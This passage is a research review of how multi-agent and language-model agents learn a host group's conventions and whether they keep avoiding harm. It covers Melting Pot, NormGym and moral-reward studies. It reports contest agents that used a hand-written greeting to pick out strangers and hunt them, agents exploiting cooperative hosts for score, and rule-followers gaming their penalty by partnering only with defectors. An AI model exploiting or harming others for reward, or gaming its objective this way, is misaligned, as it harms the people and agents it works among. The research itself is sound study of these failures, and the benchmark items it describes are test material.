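In Territory: Open, nine players claim resources by colouring them. In the 2021 version, a claimed resource starts giving reward after 100 steps, at an average of 0.01 points per step, so holding one from the start of a 1,000-step episode yields about 9 points. Players can also fire a beam, and one hit removes another player for the rest of the episode and frees every resource that player had claimed.

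In the visitor scenario, one newcomer joins eight residents that claim a lot of territory and often colour over one another's. Leibo and colleagues describe two reasonable strategies for the newcomer: it can run around the map claiming and reclaiming resources, as the residents do, or it can hold one area and shoot anyone who comes too close. They expect the second strategy to earn more if it works. The score can therefore favour an agent that ignores the residents' convention and removes them from the game.

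The V-MPO agents averaged 94.2 points on this visit, compared with 62.6 at home. They may have shot residents, or they may have been quicker at claiming. They still averaged 57.7 in the universalization scenario, where every player is a copy of the same agent and overly aggressive policies therefore do very badly, which suggests that they did not shoot indiscriminately. That score does not show how they treated strangers, because copies share the agent's habits and may never provoke it.

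Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Leibo and colleagues also trained a "prosocial" version of each agent, which shared its reward with the rest of its group. The prosocial A3C agents averaged 7.1 points as visitors, slightly less than a random agent. They may have scored poorly because they refused to shoot anyone, or because they had never learned the game well. They had earned only 19.7 points with their own group, compared with 77.3 for the ordinary A3C agents.

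The prisoner's dilemma scenarios show the conflict between exploitation and restraint more clearly. If both players cooperate, each earns 3 points. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. If both defect, each earns 1. One scenario places a single visitor among seven residents that cooperate whatever the visitor does. The universalization scenario fills all eight places with copies of the visitor.

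| Algorithm | Own reward: visiting cooperators | Own reward: with copies of itself | Shared reward: visiting cooperators | Shared reward: with copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 30.9 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 19.1 |
| OPRE | 28.2 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| V-MPO | 21.3 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 18.3 |

The agents trained on their own reward did far better than the prosocial agents as visitors, but far worse when playing with copies of themselves. Leibo and colleagues say that a rational visitor's goal in this scenario is to exploit the residents. The gap between 30.9 and 5.7 is much larger than the payoffs of 4 and 3 would suggest, probably because the player that earns less from a meeting leaves the game for 200 steps. A successful defector stays and can exploit the next resident.

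A visitor with a strong rule against harming others would therefore be among the worst performers in this scenario. Leibo and colleagues also measured the background agents' average reward, which was usually higher alongside the prosocial agents. The main exceptions were games that the prosocial agents had not learned to play properly, so they were poor partners even though they had been rewarded in training for helping others.

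Results were disappointing in both versions of the suite. In 2022, agents scored close to random on several groups of games, and prosocial agents again did worse than self-interested ones on average, although they did best in some of the social dilemmas. The agents were small networks trained from scratch, usually with one training run per algorithm and game in 2021 and three in 2022. Their results don't show how well current agents would do, but the problem with the score does not depend on how capable the agents are.

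### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in which more than 600 people took part. The 23 teams in the final round submitted agents for four games, and the organisers tested each entry on 51 new scenarios, with 80 episodes per entry. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

The highest-scoring entries often treated the background agents badly. In one recorded game of Territory: Rooms, two tested agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully. This was a resident scenario, so the background agent was the newcomer, but the tested agents clearly did not show a stranger the restraint they showed each other.

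*Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how the winning team's hand-written rules let its agents distinguish one another from background agents in Territory: Rooms. Each of the team's agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from its claiming beam, which colours walls and hurts nobody. They classed any neighbour that did not perform the same sequence as a background agent. They also greeted one another with the beam when they first met. Since there were only eight other players, they treated any player that fired it more than eight times as a background agent. They then hunted background agents whenever they could reach them.

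The greeting is an arbitrary convention that the agents used only to tell whom they could safely attack. A forager could use the passing side in the same way, sparing agents that keep left and injuring those that keep right. Its harm avoidance would then cover only its own group, as Reichlin describes in small communities. Programmers wrote the greeting rule, so the contest is not evidence that agents would learn such a rule by themselves. Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-written entries neglected background agents more than trained entries did.

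The organisers concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare. They also fitted a model to predict scores from scenario features, and visitor mode was among the most informative. Results from resident scenarios are therefore a poor substitute for those from visitor scenarios, although the model does not show whether conventions, exploitation or something else caused the difference.

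### Newer results and language-model agents

Researchers still often report results on these games as returns. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) gives normalised returns for three of them. Its best method reaches 100% on each, and an older method also reaches 100% on Bach or Stravinsky, where two players want to agree on a composer but prefer different ones. Agreeing on Bach gives one player 3 points and the other 2, and agreeing on Stravinsky reverses the scores, so groups with opposite conventions would have the same average return.

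Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained agents to adapt to partners they have never met by estimating where the partner is and what it will do next. Their method had the highest average score of those compared in all three test environments, including a Melting Pot game. A newcomer in the orchard would need a similar ability, because it sees only part of the map and has to learn from brief encounters. But the two players in these tests share one reward, so neither can gain by hurting the other, and the results are evidence only about adaptation.

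Concordia applies the same approach to language models, which act by describing the actions they attempt, while another program, the game master, determines what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest with five settings, including haggling, a labour dispute and friends choosing a pub. Contestants wrote the code around a language model but did not supply the model, and their agents faced unfamiliar partners in both resident and visitor scenarios. The agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled where they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

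Smith and colleagues' framework scores an agent by the share of the whole population that plays jointly cooperative strategies, rather than by the agent's own winnings. Exploiting a cooperative host lowers this score, which removes the worst incentive in the prisoner's dilemma visits. But the score still combines the two halves of the transfer test. A visitor can lower it by cheating its hosts or by failing to notice which pub everyone else has chosen, so a low score alone is not enough to tell whether an agent is harmful or confused.

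### Events to record

Melting Pot's games already generate an event whenever one player shoots another or eats an apple, and events can depend on who was involved and where it happened. The designers use these events to train background agents. Researchers could save the same events during an agent's visit and count harm and conformity separately.

| Game | Evidence of following the local convention | Evidence of harming residents |
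|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | Colours the newcomer is carrying at each meeting | None, since the game offers no gain from hurting others |
| Allelopathic Harvest | Colour of each berry it plants, and how much it plants for each berry it eats | Shots at residents, especially the second hit that costs the target 10 points |
| Territory: Open | Whether it claims and reclaims resources as the residents do | Residents removed from the game, and resources destroyed |

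Whether a shot breaches a harm rule depends on its context. In one resident scenario of Allelopathic Harvest, the designers expect the tested agents to shoot a stranger that keeps planting the wrong colour, so shooting there is a sanction. In one visitor scenario of the 2022 version of Territory: Open, the hosts are highly aggressive, so a newcomer that shoots may be defending itself. The log should therefore include what the target had just done. It should also include each time a resident was within range and the newcomer did not shoot, because otherwise an agent that never met anyone would appear peaceful.

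Taking resources is harder to classify. Colouring over a resident's claim reduces that resident's income, but in a group where everyone does it, nobody can count on keeping a claim. This is Dubreuil's difficulty with harms that depend on local expectations. Researchers could record these takings separately from shots and compare how often the agent takes from residents with how often residents take from one another.

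Another 2022 scenario of Territory: Open shows why even the residents' average reward is not enough to assess a newcomer's behavior. The newcomer joins eight residents that never claim territory or use the beam, so it can take whatever it wants without touching them. Agapiou and colleagues consider it rational for the newcomer to claim a very large share of the map, or all of it if it has first shot all eight residents. Shooting them would be close to gratuitous harm, since they neither compete nor threaten. But idle residents earn nothing, so their average reward would be zero whether or not they were shot, and one would need a record of shots to tell the difference.

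## Whether newcomers learn a group's arbitrary rules

In Melting Pot's visitor mode, a newcomer can earn a high reward without learning the residents' conventions. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this learning more directly by placing language models in groups with invented rules and recording whether the models followed them. Both use the term normative competence for the ability to learn through interaction which rules a group enforces, and then to act on them. In one study, the best model both followed the rule and finished its task only a little over half the time.

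Earlier research shows that an agent could acquire such rules by learning what the group punishes or by inferring them from how the residents behave.

### Learning from what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained groups of agents that had access to every punishment in the group, including those that happened out of their sight. The lessons come from moments when one agent has another within range of its beam. Each agent has a classifier, a network that takes in what the first agent saw just before such a moment and outputs a probability *p* that it will fire. Training then adjusts the classifier to reduce its error:

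error = −*z* log *p* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)

Here *z* is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1 if the agent fired and 2.3 if it didn't, so confident mistakes change the classifier most.

The agent's policy receives the prediction as an extra input. The agent also gets a bonus for firing when *p* is at least 0.5 and a penalty for firing when *p* is lower. In the main experiments, the penalty is twice as large as the bonus. The agent therefore learns to punish what the group punishes. It learns to obey because the other agents' beams freeze it and can make it lose points.

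In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers planted more than half the field in one colour on average and earned more than groups without them. Some groups with classifiers settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those that planted nothing, the classifiers learned to approve of planting blue. The mechanism can evidently spread a convention regardless of its merits, and Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games it might select only harmful or unfair norms.

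These agents developed their rules together, so the experiment does not show how one of them would fare in another group, though the design suggests that it might struggle. The researchers stopped training the classifiers partway through because, in a version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then declined. One possible reason is that once a behaviour disappears, nobody punishes it, and the classifier stops predicting that the group would disapprove. A moved agent with a frozen classifier would keep predicting its home group's punishments, and it might punish residents for following their own convention. If its classifier kept learning, it would still get little evidence of a rule that every resident obeyed.

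The classifier also takes only a single image as input. One image is enough in the berry game because an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted. A forager that had just crossed the loose stones would look like any other, so such a classifier could learn a ban on the shortcut only from encounters on the shortcut.

### Inferring rules from conduct

A newcomer can do without punishments if it assumes that the residents have rules in common. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built an agent on that assumption. It starts with 68 possible rules and gives each a low probability. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering another agent's territory to get apples. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is dirty. Whenever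 a resident acts, the newcomer calculates how likely that action would be if the resident were pursuing its own interests within a given rule. It then updates the rule's probability:

*P*(rule | action) ∝ *P*(action | rule) × *P*(rule)

Suppose a newcomer to the orchard starts with a 5% probability that the residents have a taboo on blue berries. It expects a resident to walk past a ripe blue bush 95% of the time if the taboo exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Each resident that walks past multiplies the odds of a taboo by 1.9, so after ten of them the probability is about 97%. Seeing one resident eat a blue berry would divide the odds by ten.

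In Oldenburg and Tan's main experiment, the newcomer joined three experienced residents that followed five rules, and it accepted a rule once it assigned at least a 95% probability to the rule being real. Within 300 steps it had accepted 83% of the residents' rules on average, while earlier agents that learned from punishments had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Watching for longer lowered this share, which had been 47% a quarter of the way through the episode.

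Some of the false rules came from accidents of the environment. The residents cleaned the river so regularly that nobody moved while it was more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer inferred a ban on moving at such times. The newcomer also underestimated a real rule, that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer was only about 40% confident that the obligation existed.

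Prohibitions were also easier to pass on than obligations. When new agents repeatedly replaced old ones in a group of six, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The groups did not reliably pass on obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each obligation applied to a single role and a new agent had just one other agent in that role to watch. A moved agent will therefore probably pick up some conventions much faster than others.

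An agent of this kind has no separate category for harm. If its hosts stayed off the shortcut for any reason, it would come to believe the shortcut was banned, and each resident that crossed the stones would weaken that belief. It would also obey whatever rule it inferred, because Oldenburg and Tan built a large penalty for breaking rules into its goals. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about what a newcomer can learn, but little about whether it would choose to comply.

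### Fifty invented norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn rules they could not have known beforehand. The newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine other agents and has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies to everyone. The simulation lets agents break the norm but marks offenders with a red cross for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each breach, twice what it earns for reaching a goal.

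The norms fall into four families. The table's last two columns show how often two leading models succeeded in the café.

| Family | Number of norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% |
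| Allocation | 11 | Agents leave by different doors according to shirt colour | 30.3% | 48.5% |

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it writes down its best guess, using a record of the last ten steps and up to five earlier occasions when it was at fault. One resident ignores the norm, so there is always some punishment to observe. The final guess stays fixed during the tests. Half of the tests take place in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and half in buildings the newcomer has never seen, such as a bank or a library. In every test the shortest route breaks the norm. Li and colleagues count a joint success only when the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

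| | Café | New building |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Performance fell only slightly in new buildings, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a route through the café. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, about five in six of its failures disappeared, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, covering 25 norms in all, and the human figure uses only the best result for each norm. It therefore shows that the tests are solvable, not how well people do on average. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores may understate what current agents can do.

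The results also depend heavily on which convention is tested. Opus 5 did three times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on queues but much worse on the allocation norms, so a transfer test with only one convention could make either model look like the better learner.

Li and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, each for a million steps with a single norm. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, the simpler type of network completed every task in the café but kept to the norm in only 6.7% of tests. Adding penalties raised the share of tests in which it did both to only 8.0%, and its average task score fell from 100% to 10.7%. With penalties, it spent more than half its steps waiting, and in 19% of tests it only waited. In the orchard, researchers would need to check that a forager that never broke the norm was also collecting berries.

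### What the models learned from

Another language model rated how closely each guess matched the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. Their guesses improved most after their own breaches, less after other agents' breaches and hardly at all after watching agents comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from anyone in a different social group. Between steps 40 and 96 it watched other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but it revised its guess only after a penalty of its own. Most human participants, by contrast, reported relying on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

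Learning a convention such as the passing side by breaking it may cause only a few collisions, but learning a harm rule this way would mean injuring someone first. If a newcomer to the orchard had no rule about the shortcut and learned as these models do, it might have to send stones down on a picker before it understood that the residents object.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was simply copying its neighbours. They took eight norms that it had solved perfectly and gave every resident an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after each move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, but it did worse on the two that banned a particular door. In one of these, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way. The results are some evidence against simple copying, but they are limited because the model could have copied a harmless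 habit and still passed, and because the test covered only norms that it had already solved perfectly.

When Li and colleagues broke Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% were rules that did not exist and another 29% only restated its instructions. For example, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Tan's agent, which works in a completely different way, made the same kind of mistake. A newcomer can thus follow a real convention while obeying imaginary ones, and a measure that counts only breaches will not detect this.

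Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether a move broke a norm raised its accuracy at this from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success stayed at zero. Training it both to judge moves and to choose permitted ones raised joint success to 13.7%, or seven of 51 tests. Even then, it barely revised its guesses in response to other agents' behaviour. Larger models might gain more from the same training.

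### Copying quirks along with the rule

In NormGym, a penalty immediately follows the offending move. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied a less informative sanction. Two language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions, and a newcomer does better if it can read their reasoning. The two models share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed a hidden rule, and otherwise they answer "No response." The 48 rules included adding a star symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs, opening with the made-up word "gramblix" and replacing "and" with "drendal".

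The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the 50 questions went on. With only a record of its last ten discussions, it largely failed to follow the rules, even when it was Claude Sonnet. This may be due as much to the instructions as to the model, because they told the newcomer to find constructive ways of restarting a discussion if others wouldn't engage but did not mention a rule. In NormGym, the models had to state a guess at the norm on every step, so they knew to look for one. A forager that moves to a new orchard would not be prompted to guess.

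The researchers then added a component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the group. One version imitated past conversations. The others first wrote down a suspected rule, and one of these did so by comparing successful messages with rejected ones. These additions helped considerably, but results varied with the kind of rule. Newcomers followed a rule about 61% of the time when it needed one small insertion and 17% of the time when it required an exact count.

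Newcomers could also follow equally complex rules at very different rates. With the same model and editing method, one newcomer began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule called for it, but followed the equivalent rule for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. Likewise, the two conventions in a transfer test might work equally well for their groups even if one is harder to learn. Researchers could detect this by moving agents in both directions, from left-passers to right-passers and from right-passers to left-passers.

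In a further experiment, individual members of the group had quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers that followed the rule best were also the most likely to copy the quirks, and many copied them more often than they followed the rule. In one group, the only rule was to include a lightning symbol. The newcomer identified this rule but concluded that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Versions of the newcomers that paid attention to rejected messages copied the quirks somewhat less.

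Wynn and colleagues next limited messages to 200 words and gave group members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps, so that copying the quirks left less room for anything else. A selective newcomer would have dropped the quirks and kept the rule, but accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply in nearly every version. Both scores fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model. The versions that had copied most before declined most, which suggests that they kept copying. However, the long quirks may also have made the real rule harder to notice, so a direct count of copied quirks would be better evidence than the fall in scores.

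These results are less favourable than those from NormGym's distractor test, perhaps partly because the sanctions differ. A red cross points to a particular move, while a refusal could be due to anything in the message. To find the cause, the newcomer would have to leave out one feature at a time and see whether the other agents still replied. The models that did the editing were also mostly smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol.

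### Over-imitation in people

People copy pointless actions too, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a typical experiment described by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), a child watches someone obtain a reward through a series of actions, one of which is unnecessary. Most children then copy the unnecessary action. If a puppet leaves it out, they often object that the puppet has made a mistake, which suggests that they see the action as part of how the task should be done. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* summarises research showing that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop steps they can see are irrelevant.

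Wynn and colleagues argue that children, unlike the models, copy selectively, citing research in which preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when doing so had a material cost. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, since Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues report in their review *Over-imitation* that adults also tend to copy actions they can see are unnecessary. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of such copying among both children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, and suggests that fairly indiscriminate copying continues beyond early childhood. Children in some of these experiments also have an easier problem in one respect, because a transparent box lets them see which actions matter, whereas a newcomer to the debate has to infer this from other agents' replies.

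In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children imitated antisocial and prosocial models equally, and preferred the prosocial ones only once they knew more than one way to do the task. A newcomer to the orchard may similarly copy the shortcut if it has seen no other route to the best bushes.

### Missed conventions and borrowed habits

A low adoption rate in the transfer test could therefore mean only that the newcomers have not noticed which side the residents pass on. With language models, researchers can check this by telling some newcomers the local rule, as Li and colleagues did. If those newcomers comply and the others don't, the others failed to detect the rule. If newcomers keep to the left even after being told, they are either unwilling or unable to change. Researchers can't run this check on reinforcement learners that don't understand language. The nearest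 substitute is to train a comparison agent in the host population to see whether it can learn the convention at all.

A high adoption rate is also ambiguous, because a newcomer that copies everything would pick up its hosts' harmful habits along with their conventions. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, newcomers copied a quirk even when not every resident had it, so one careless resident might be enough to pass on a harmful habit. Researchers could give the residents a harmless habit that nobody enforces, such as circling each bush before picking. A newcomer that changed sides without adopting the habit would be doing more than imitating.

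Neither study tested the main hypothesis, because neither included a harm rule. In NormGym, the closest thing to harm is a collision, which can push a resident into a neighbouring space but does not injure it. The newcomers also had no training in a rival population, so they didn't have to give up one convention to learn another.

NormGym already has the norms needed for that second task. They include pairs of opposites, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around the room and moving on odd or even turns. Researchers could place a newcomer in a clockwise café for 200 steps, move it to an anticlockwise one, let it keep its guess about the norm, and compare it with a newcomer that arrives with no guess. This would show how much an old convention interferes with learning a new one, at least when the old one is a sentence in the model's instructions. A habit trained into an agent's weights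 may be harder to change.

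## Whether harm avoidance survives contrary teaching or company

The hypothesis predicts that a newcomer will give up its old conventions but keep avoiding harm, even when the agents around it don't or when its new surroundings reward harm. A move can change the newcomer's partners, payoffs, teaching and local majority all at once. Published experiments have changed these one or two at a time, and most measured verdicts, opinions or choices in small payoff games, not injuries.

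### Teaching a program the opposite

The closest precedent for the full contrast comes from research on programs that judge right and wrong. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) argued that a system trained only on people's evaluations is right about morality by luck, because bad data would have taught it the opposite just as easily. One example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up abusive opinions from Twitter users and went offline the day it was released.

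Olson proposed measuring this dependence on luck by turning Turiel's questions about authority and generality into a training procedure. Researchers would first train a system on ordinary evaluations, such as "you should not hit others with a bat", and then on the same statements with the evaluations reversed and local exceptions added, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop. They would then count the moral breaches the system still called wrong and the breaches of convention it now accepted. These figures correspond to the retention and adoption rates in the orchard, except that they are based on verdicts rather than actions.

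Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, ran a version of this test. They took 133 descriptions of breaches from earlier studies of the moral–conventional distinction and reversed the evaluations to create an "Inverted World", where hitting people, talking back to a teacher and eating with one's fingers were obligatory. Two versions of a program learned from this material, one with five moral principles built in and one without any. Without duplicates, the test covered 34 moral cases and 75 conventional ones.

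| | Moral verdicts kept | Reversed conventions adopted |
|---|---|---|
| **With built-in principles** | 28 of 34 | 74 of 75 |
| **Without them** | 0 of 34 | 75 of 75 |

Both versions store a norm as an act, a context and a verdict of obligatory, optional or impermissible. They combine the evidence for each verdict into a lower and an upper bound on its support, and accept the verdict if the midpoint is at least 0.9. In the first version, five built-in principles override anything learned this way. Four forbid harming an agent, treating people unfairly, hindering someone's freedom and hindering access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others.

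When asked about an act, this version searches its general knowledge for a connection to one of the principles, using the following rule:

if *x* implies *y*, and *y* is forbidden, then *x* is forbidden

For example, its knowledge base classifies a dog as an agent and kicking an agent as a way of harming it. Kicking a dog therefore counts as harming an agent, which is forbidden. The program uses trainers' statements only when it finds no connection to a principle, so repeatedly telling it that kicking dogs is good does not change this conclusion.

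All six failures concerned duties to help, because inferences about duties run in the opposite direction from inferences about prohibitions. If *x* is obligatory and *x* implies *y*, then *y* is obligatory too. Sharing is a way of helping, so a duty to share would imply a duty to help, but the reverse doesn't hold because there are other ways to help. The program therefore could not infer that it ought to share, and it followed the reversed teaching instead. It kept all 27 of the verdicts that rested on prohibitions, but only one of the seven that rested on the duty to help. A forager built this way might refuse to dislodge stones whichever group it joined, yet learn from its hosts to walk past an injured picker.

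Olson and Forbus built the distinction between moral and conventional breaches into the program, so no amount of contrary teaching could have overturned a verdict once the program had derived it from a principle. The experiment mainly tested whether the program could connect the right acts to the principles. Its one error on conventions was of this kind, since it classed talking back to a teacher as harm. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a breach was moral or conventional, the researchers relabelled it to match their principles, which made the task tidier than real life.

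Olson had anticipated a deeper form of the objection, that built-in principles just put the programmers' authority above everyone else's. Olson replied that sufficiently abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook, but conceded that the objection was serious.

The version without principles is a better guide to what an ordinary learner might do. It reversed both its moral and conventional verdicts, as expected of a system that treats all teaching the same way. However, Olson and Forbus trained it only on the Inverted World, skipping the first stage of Olson's proposal. It had no earlier moral verdicts to lose, so its score of 0 out of 34 doesn't show how quickly contrary teaching would erase them. The two-stage procedure would be closer to the case of a moved agent, which has already learned from another population.

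Language models have such a history, and a little further training can change their moral verdicts. *MoralReason* (2025) used 150 steps of reinforcement learning to steer a model towards a chosen ethical theory. After training in deontological ethics, which judges acts by rules and duties, the model's score for agreement with that theory on unfamiliar dilemmas rose by 0.450 to 0.657. Training towards utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, also worked, but virtue ethics was harder to teach. The result shows that training can affect cases it never mentioned, so a few lessons in the host population could change a newcomer's conduct well beyond the situations those lessons covered. It doesn't show that similar training would remove a model's objection to gratuitous injury, because none of these theories approves of it.

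### A taboo with nobody to enforce it

Agents in the poisonous berry game may seem to learn a harm rule for themselves. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played in each episode.

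Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effects came too late for them to identify the cause. When a taboo was in place, punishment soon followed the mistake, and the time they spent poisoned fell quickly. Agents that also had the silly taboo learned to avoid the poison even faster. In the middle of training, their groups collected more total reward than groups with only the useful taboo, even after subtracting what the extra punishments took away.

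Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Chasing an offender and hitting it with the beam is the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn it. Once punishment is reliable, agents can learn what to avoid. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more at the start spent much less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

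Because the poison hurts only the agent that eats it, these results provide no evidence about harm to others. But one of the study's tests resembles part of a move between populations. The researchers took agents out of their groups at various stages of training, stopped them from learning and put each one in an empty room with a single berry for up to 30 steps. Agents from groups with a taboo avoided the poisonous berry even though nobody was there to punish them. Agents from groups with two taboos also avoided the harmless berry that the second taboo covered.

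A forager with frozen weights could likewise stay off the shortcut purely out of habit. Researchers could check this by also giving its home population a silly taboo, then seeing whether the forager kept both rules among hosts that enforced neither.

### Moral rewards in unfamiliar games

Another way to teach harm avoidance is to build it into an agent's reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this by training a small language model, Gemma 2, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Melting Pot's. Some agents lost 3 points for defecting against an opponent that had cooperated in the previous round. Others received the sum of both players' payoffs. The prompt was always to choose the action that would achieve the highest possible score, so an agent that refrained from exploiting its opponent was acting against its instructions.

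The agents trained for 1,000 episodes against an opponent that copied their last move. Those with the penalty almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators. Tennant and colleagues also trained other agents by rewarding them with their own game payoffs for 500 episodes, which taught them to defect, and then with a moral reward for another 500. In later tests, these agents played much like those that had received a moral reward throughout.

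The experiments changed rewards only from selfish to moral. A forager that kept learning among hosts who profited from the shortcut would face the opposite change, and could adapt to it just as easily.

The researchers then tested the agents in four new games, with new names for the two actions and a partner that chose at random. The agents trained with the penalty almost never defected after their partner cooperated. Those trained on the sum of payoffs nearly always cooperated. However, "cooperate" in these games is only a label for the first of two actions, and the payoffs determine whether it benefits the partner. The averages below are calculated from the payoff tables, assuming the partner chooses each action half the time.

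| Game | Partner's average points if the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (used in training) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In the last game, mutual defection earns each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so an agent that cared about the pair's total should defect. The agents trained on exactly that total kept cooperating, even though cooperation, which used to help their partner, no longer did.

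The researchers also restored the original action names but swapped their meanings, so that the word for cooperating now meant defecting. Agents kept choosing the familiar word, which made the selfish agents appear very moral and the morally trained ones appear worse. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns in the payoff table also made the selfish agents look more cooperative than the others. So when the action names were entirely new, the agents may simply have matched the first new name to the first old one.

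These results come from a model with about 2 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, which might reason about the payoffs more reliably. Researchers could still easily test for the weakness in the orchard by securing the stones on the shortcut and loosening those on the long way round. An agent that avoids injuring others should switch to the shortcut, while one that has only learned to stay off the shortcut would keep taking the long way and send stones down on the pickers.

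### Restraint in mixed company

The new games changed the payoffs and the partner but did not place the agent in a group. An earlier study by the same team, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), varied the group. It trained nine kinds of population, each with 16 agents. Eight agents in a population shared one type of reward, and the other eight each had a different one. Four types of reward favoured moral behaviour, one was purely selfish, and four were antisocial, such as a reward for reducing everyone's payoff. In each episode, every agent saw what the others had last done, chose a partner, and played a prisoner's dilemma with it.

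Selfish agents almost always defected in most populations, but they learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time where most of the others were rewarded for equal payoffs. They also cooperated more at first where most were rewarded for the total payoff, but their rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. An agent with no concern for others can evidently be restrained by the agents around it, at least while they are present. A forager from a considerate home population might have avoided the shortcut for the same reason, and moving it to a different population would reveal this.

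In the most surprising result, agents that lost 5 points for defecting against a recent cooperator learned to cooperate almost every time when they were the majority. Yet their population as a whole reached only about 60% cooperation, compared with about 70% in the two most cooperative populations. The rule-followers mostly chose habitual defectors as partners, which was the safest way to avoid the penalty because an agent that plays only with defectors can never betray a cooperator. The defectors exploited them and earned especially high scores.

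An agent can never break its rule yet still enable others to do harm, by avoiding situations where the rule applies. In the orchard, a newcomer might never injure anyone because it leaves the best bushes to the most aggressive residents. Researchers could rule this out by assigning some meetings, so the newcomer can't choose whom it deals with or where.

No agent moved between these populations. All 16 agents learned together from the start, and each kept the same type of reward throughout. A rule-follower surrounded by defectors still lost points for betraying a cooperator, so it always had a reason not to. Moving an agent could remove that reason if the penalty came from its old neighbours' beams and its new neighbours didn't use theirs.

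### Agreeing with the wrong majority

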